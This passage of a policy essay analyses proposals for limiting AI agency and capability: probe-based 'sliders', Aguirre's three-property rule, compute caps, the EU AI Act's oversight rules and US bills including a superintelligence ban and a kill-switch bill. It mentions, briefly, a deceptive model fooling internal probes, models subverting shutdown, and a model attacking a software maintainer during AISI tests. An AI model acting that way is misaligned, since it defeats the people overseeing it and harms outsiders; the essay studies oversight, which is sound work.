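It would adjust the strength of the shift, α, until a second probe gave the target reading. A shift of α = 1 would move that reading by one standard deviation on a set of calibration tasks.

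Boddy and Joseph have not tried this on any model, and they offer the three dimensions only as a starting point. They imagine that agents in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence. Regulators could require tests before deployment and set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. For the gravest risks, the law would set a ceiling beyond which nobody could develop or deploy a system.

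Such a ceiling removes no actions, so a system with its sliders turned down could still reach every outcome that its tools allow. The ceiling would have to work by making the system less inclined to look for harmful outcomes. That is closer to shaping the system's goals than to limiting its action space, and it is not binding as a missing tool can be. It might still prevent some of the same harm, since persistence is part of why a system looks for another route after a request is refused.

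Boddy and Joseph argue that a deceptive system would find it harder to manipulate these internal readings than its answers. This is plausible, but the software keeps adjusting the model until the second probe gives the right number, and that could happen without the model's behavior changing to match. Regulators would need separate tests to check whether the behavior had changed. They would also need to know that a reading of 0.3 means the same thing in two models that organize information differently. Boddy and Joseph expect their calibration to ensure this, but nobody has checked.

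Developers probably wouldn't accept low ceilings voluntarily, because customers pay for agents that keep going when something fails. Enforcement would also require access to each model's internals. If a developer released a model for download, users could run it without the sliders.

### Any two of three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would instead set limits by type of system. He defines AGI by three properties, which are autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre thinks this combination creates the most acute risks and that nobody should build such a system unless they can show that it is safe and controllable. He would allow systems with any two of the properties.

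| Autonomous | General | Highly intelligent | Aguirre's example | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Ordinary, based on fault |
| Yes | No | Yes | A self-driving car | Ordinary, plus existing regulation |
| No | Yes | Yes | A passive system largely incapable of independent action | Ordinary, based on fault |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Full AGI | Strict, and in some cases criminal |

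He would begin with liability rather than an outright ban on the combination, because legislators could act on it faster. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. This would directly address harms to outsiders. In the earlier $10 million feature example, the developer would also have to cover outsiders' expected losses, and would do better to remove the feature.

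But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to sue the company. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing risks on that scale. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter on the Keep the Future Human website, also proposes licenses for developing and deploying powerful systems. Regulators would grant these licenses based on safety cases and audits, and courts could also halt dangerous work.

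As a backstop, governments would cap the computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. The total is about 25 times what Osogami estimates for training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024. Governments could enforce the caps through the few companies that make the necessary chips, and through chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their license. The caps restrict a system's abilities rather than its actions, and they would weaken over time. Aguirre cites research in which the computation needed to recognize images equally well fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, matching their performance five years later would take only about 1% as much computation.

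Whether the three-property rule would be binding depends heavily on how people use the passive systems it permits. These are much like oracles and tool AIs, and a customer can connect one to software that acts on its answers, as with Scientist AI. Aguirre's proposal would partly cover this case by making people liable for operating a dangerous system as well as for creating it. Liability would also be joint, so a victim could claim the full amount from any one of those responsible. Joint liability gives the original developer a reason to watch what customers do with its model, but it may not deter a customer who has little to lose.

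Aguirre answers the objection that regulation harms innovation by arguing that good regulation only redirects it. This is more plausible for jobs that need only two of the three properties, such as driving. Companies that sell general-purpose agents are already working to increase all three, so for them the rule would be a deliberate limit that makes them give up a lot.

### Human oversight in the European Union

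Unlike these proposals, the EU's AI Act is already law, but its human oversight rules don't yet apply. Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses. An agent used for ordinary office work may fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limitations, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system's design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These provisions let people intervene but don't make the system wait for them, so they prevent harm only if someone notices the problem and acts in time.

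One paragraph does create an approval gate. If a remote biometric system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd, identifies someone, the organization using it can't act on the result until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them missed 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 1%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph might well make the same mistake. Lawmakers can also waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

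In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. National authorities will check most systems. The EU's AI Office will supervise some, with powers to inspect companies, order corrections and impose fines.

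According to the regulation, the delay was partly due to late technical standards, and complying had become more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Companies wouldn't have needed this much relief from a duty they were already meeting for their own reasons, so the oversight rules, or at least the work of proving compliance with them, look like a deliberate limit.

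Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only postponed the problem. Aguirre finds the Act too weak because it is hard to enforce against American companies, exempts military AI, and doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. People don't always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because they often can't tell how it reached them.

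### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill targets what systems are able to do rather than which actions they may take. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to match human performance across such a range.

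The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. The department would monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The ban would be more binding than any cap on actions if people obeyed it, because a system that is never built can't cause harm. But it would directly govern only the United States. Its sponsors want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent development elsewhere. The department would also have to recognize a forbidden ability before it could act, and tests can miss one.

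Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026). Their support suggests that even some insiders don't expect the companies to stop voluntarily.

Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done. The bill lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate this research, so by their own account the bill would ban systems already in use. Schlangen also notes that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well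 as intentional ones. In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Schlangen points out that the original bill uses that term once and never defines it.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, like the attack on the software maintainer during AISI's tests. Like Aguirre's proposal, this would give developers a financial reason to choose limits without specifying which ones. Whether those limits constrained the models would depend on the developers' choices and on what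 the evaluators noticed. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

Another bill would require something closer to the EU's stop button, but for a whole company. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal from July to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models the department considers too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to do so. A shutdown can't undo what a model has already done, and it may not reach copies running outside the company.

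### Military decisions

After President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (2026) ("SI" is the US government's abbreviation for AI) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

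Osogami noted in 2025 that the two countries had already agreed on a narrower limit, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That limit at least specifies a kind of action to keep from AI systems. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, chooses the targets in the morning and leaves the rest to software, or monitors the strikes and can stop them. Only the first requires a person to decide on each strike, and even then the officer may have only seconds to do so.

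Nobody outside the two governments has a text to check their conduct against, and Bessent's account mentions no inspector. Each military would also have reason to doubt the other's restraint, because a faster opponent could exploit the time spent waiting for a person's approval. An inspector could count missiles, but a weapon that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.
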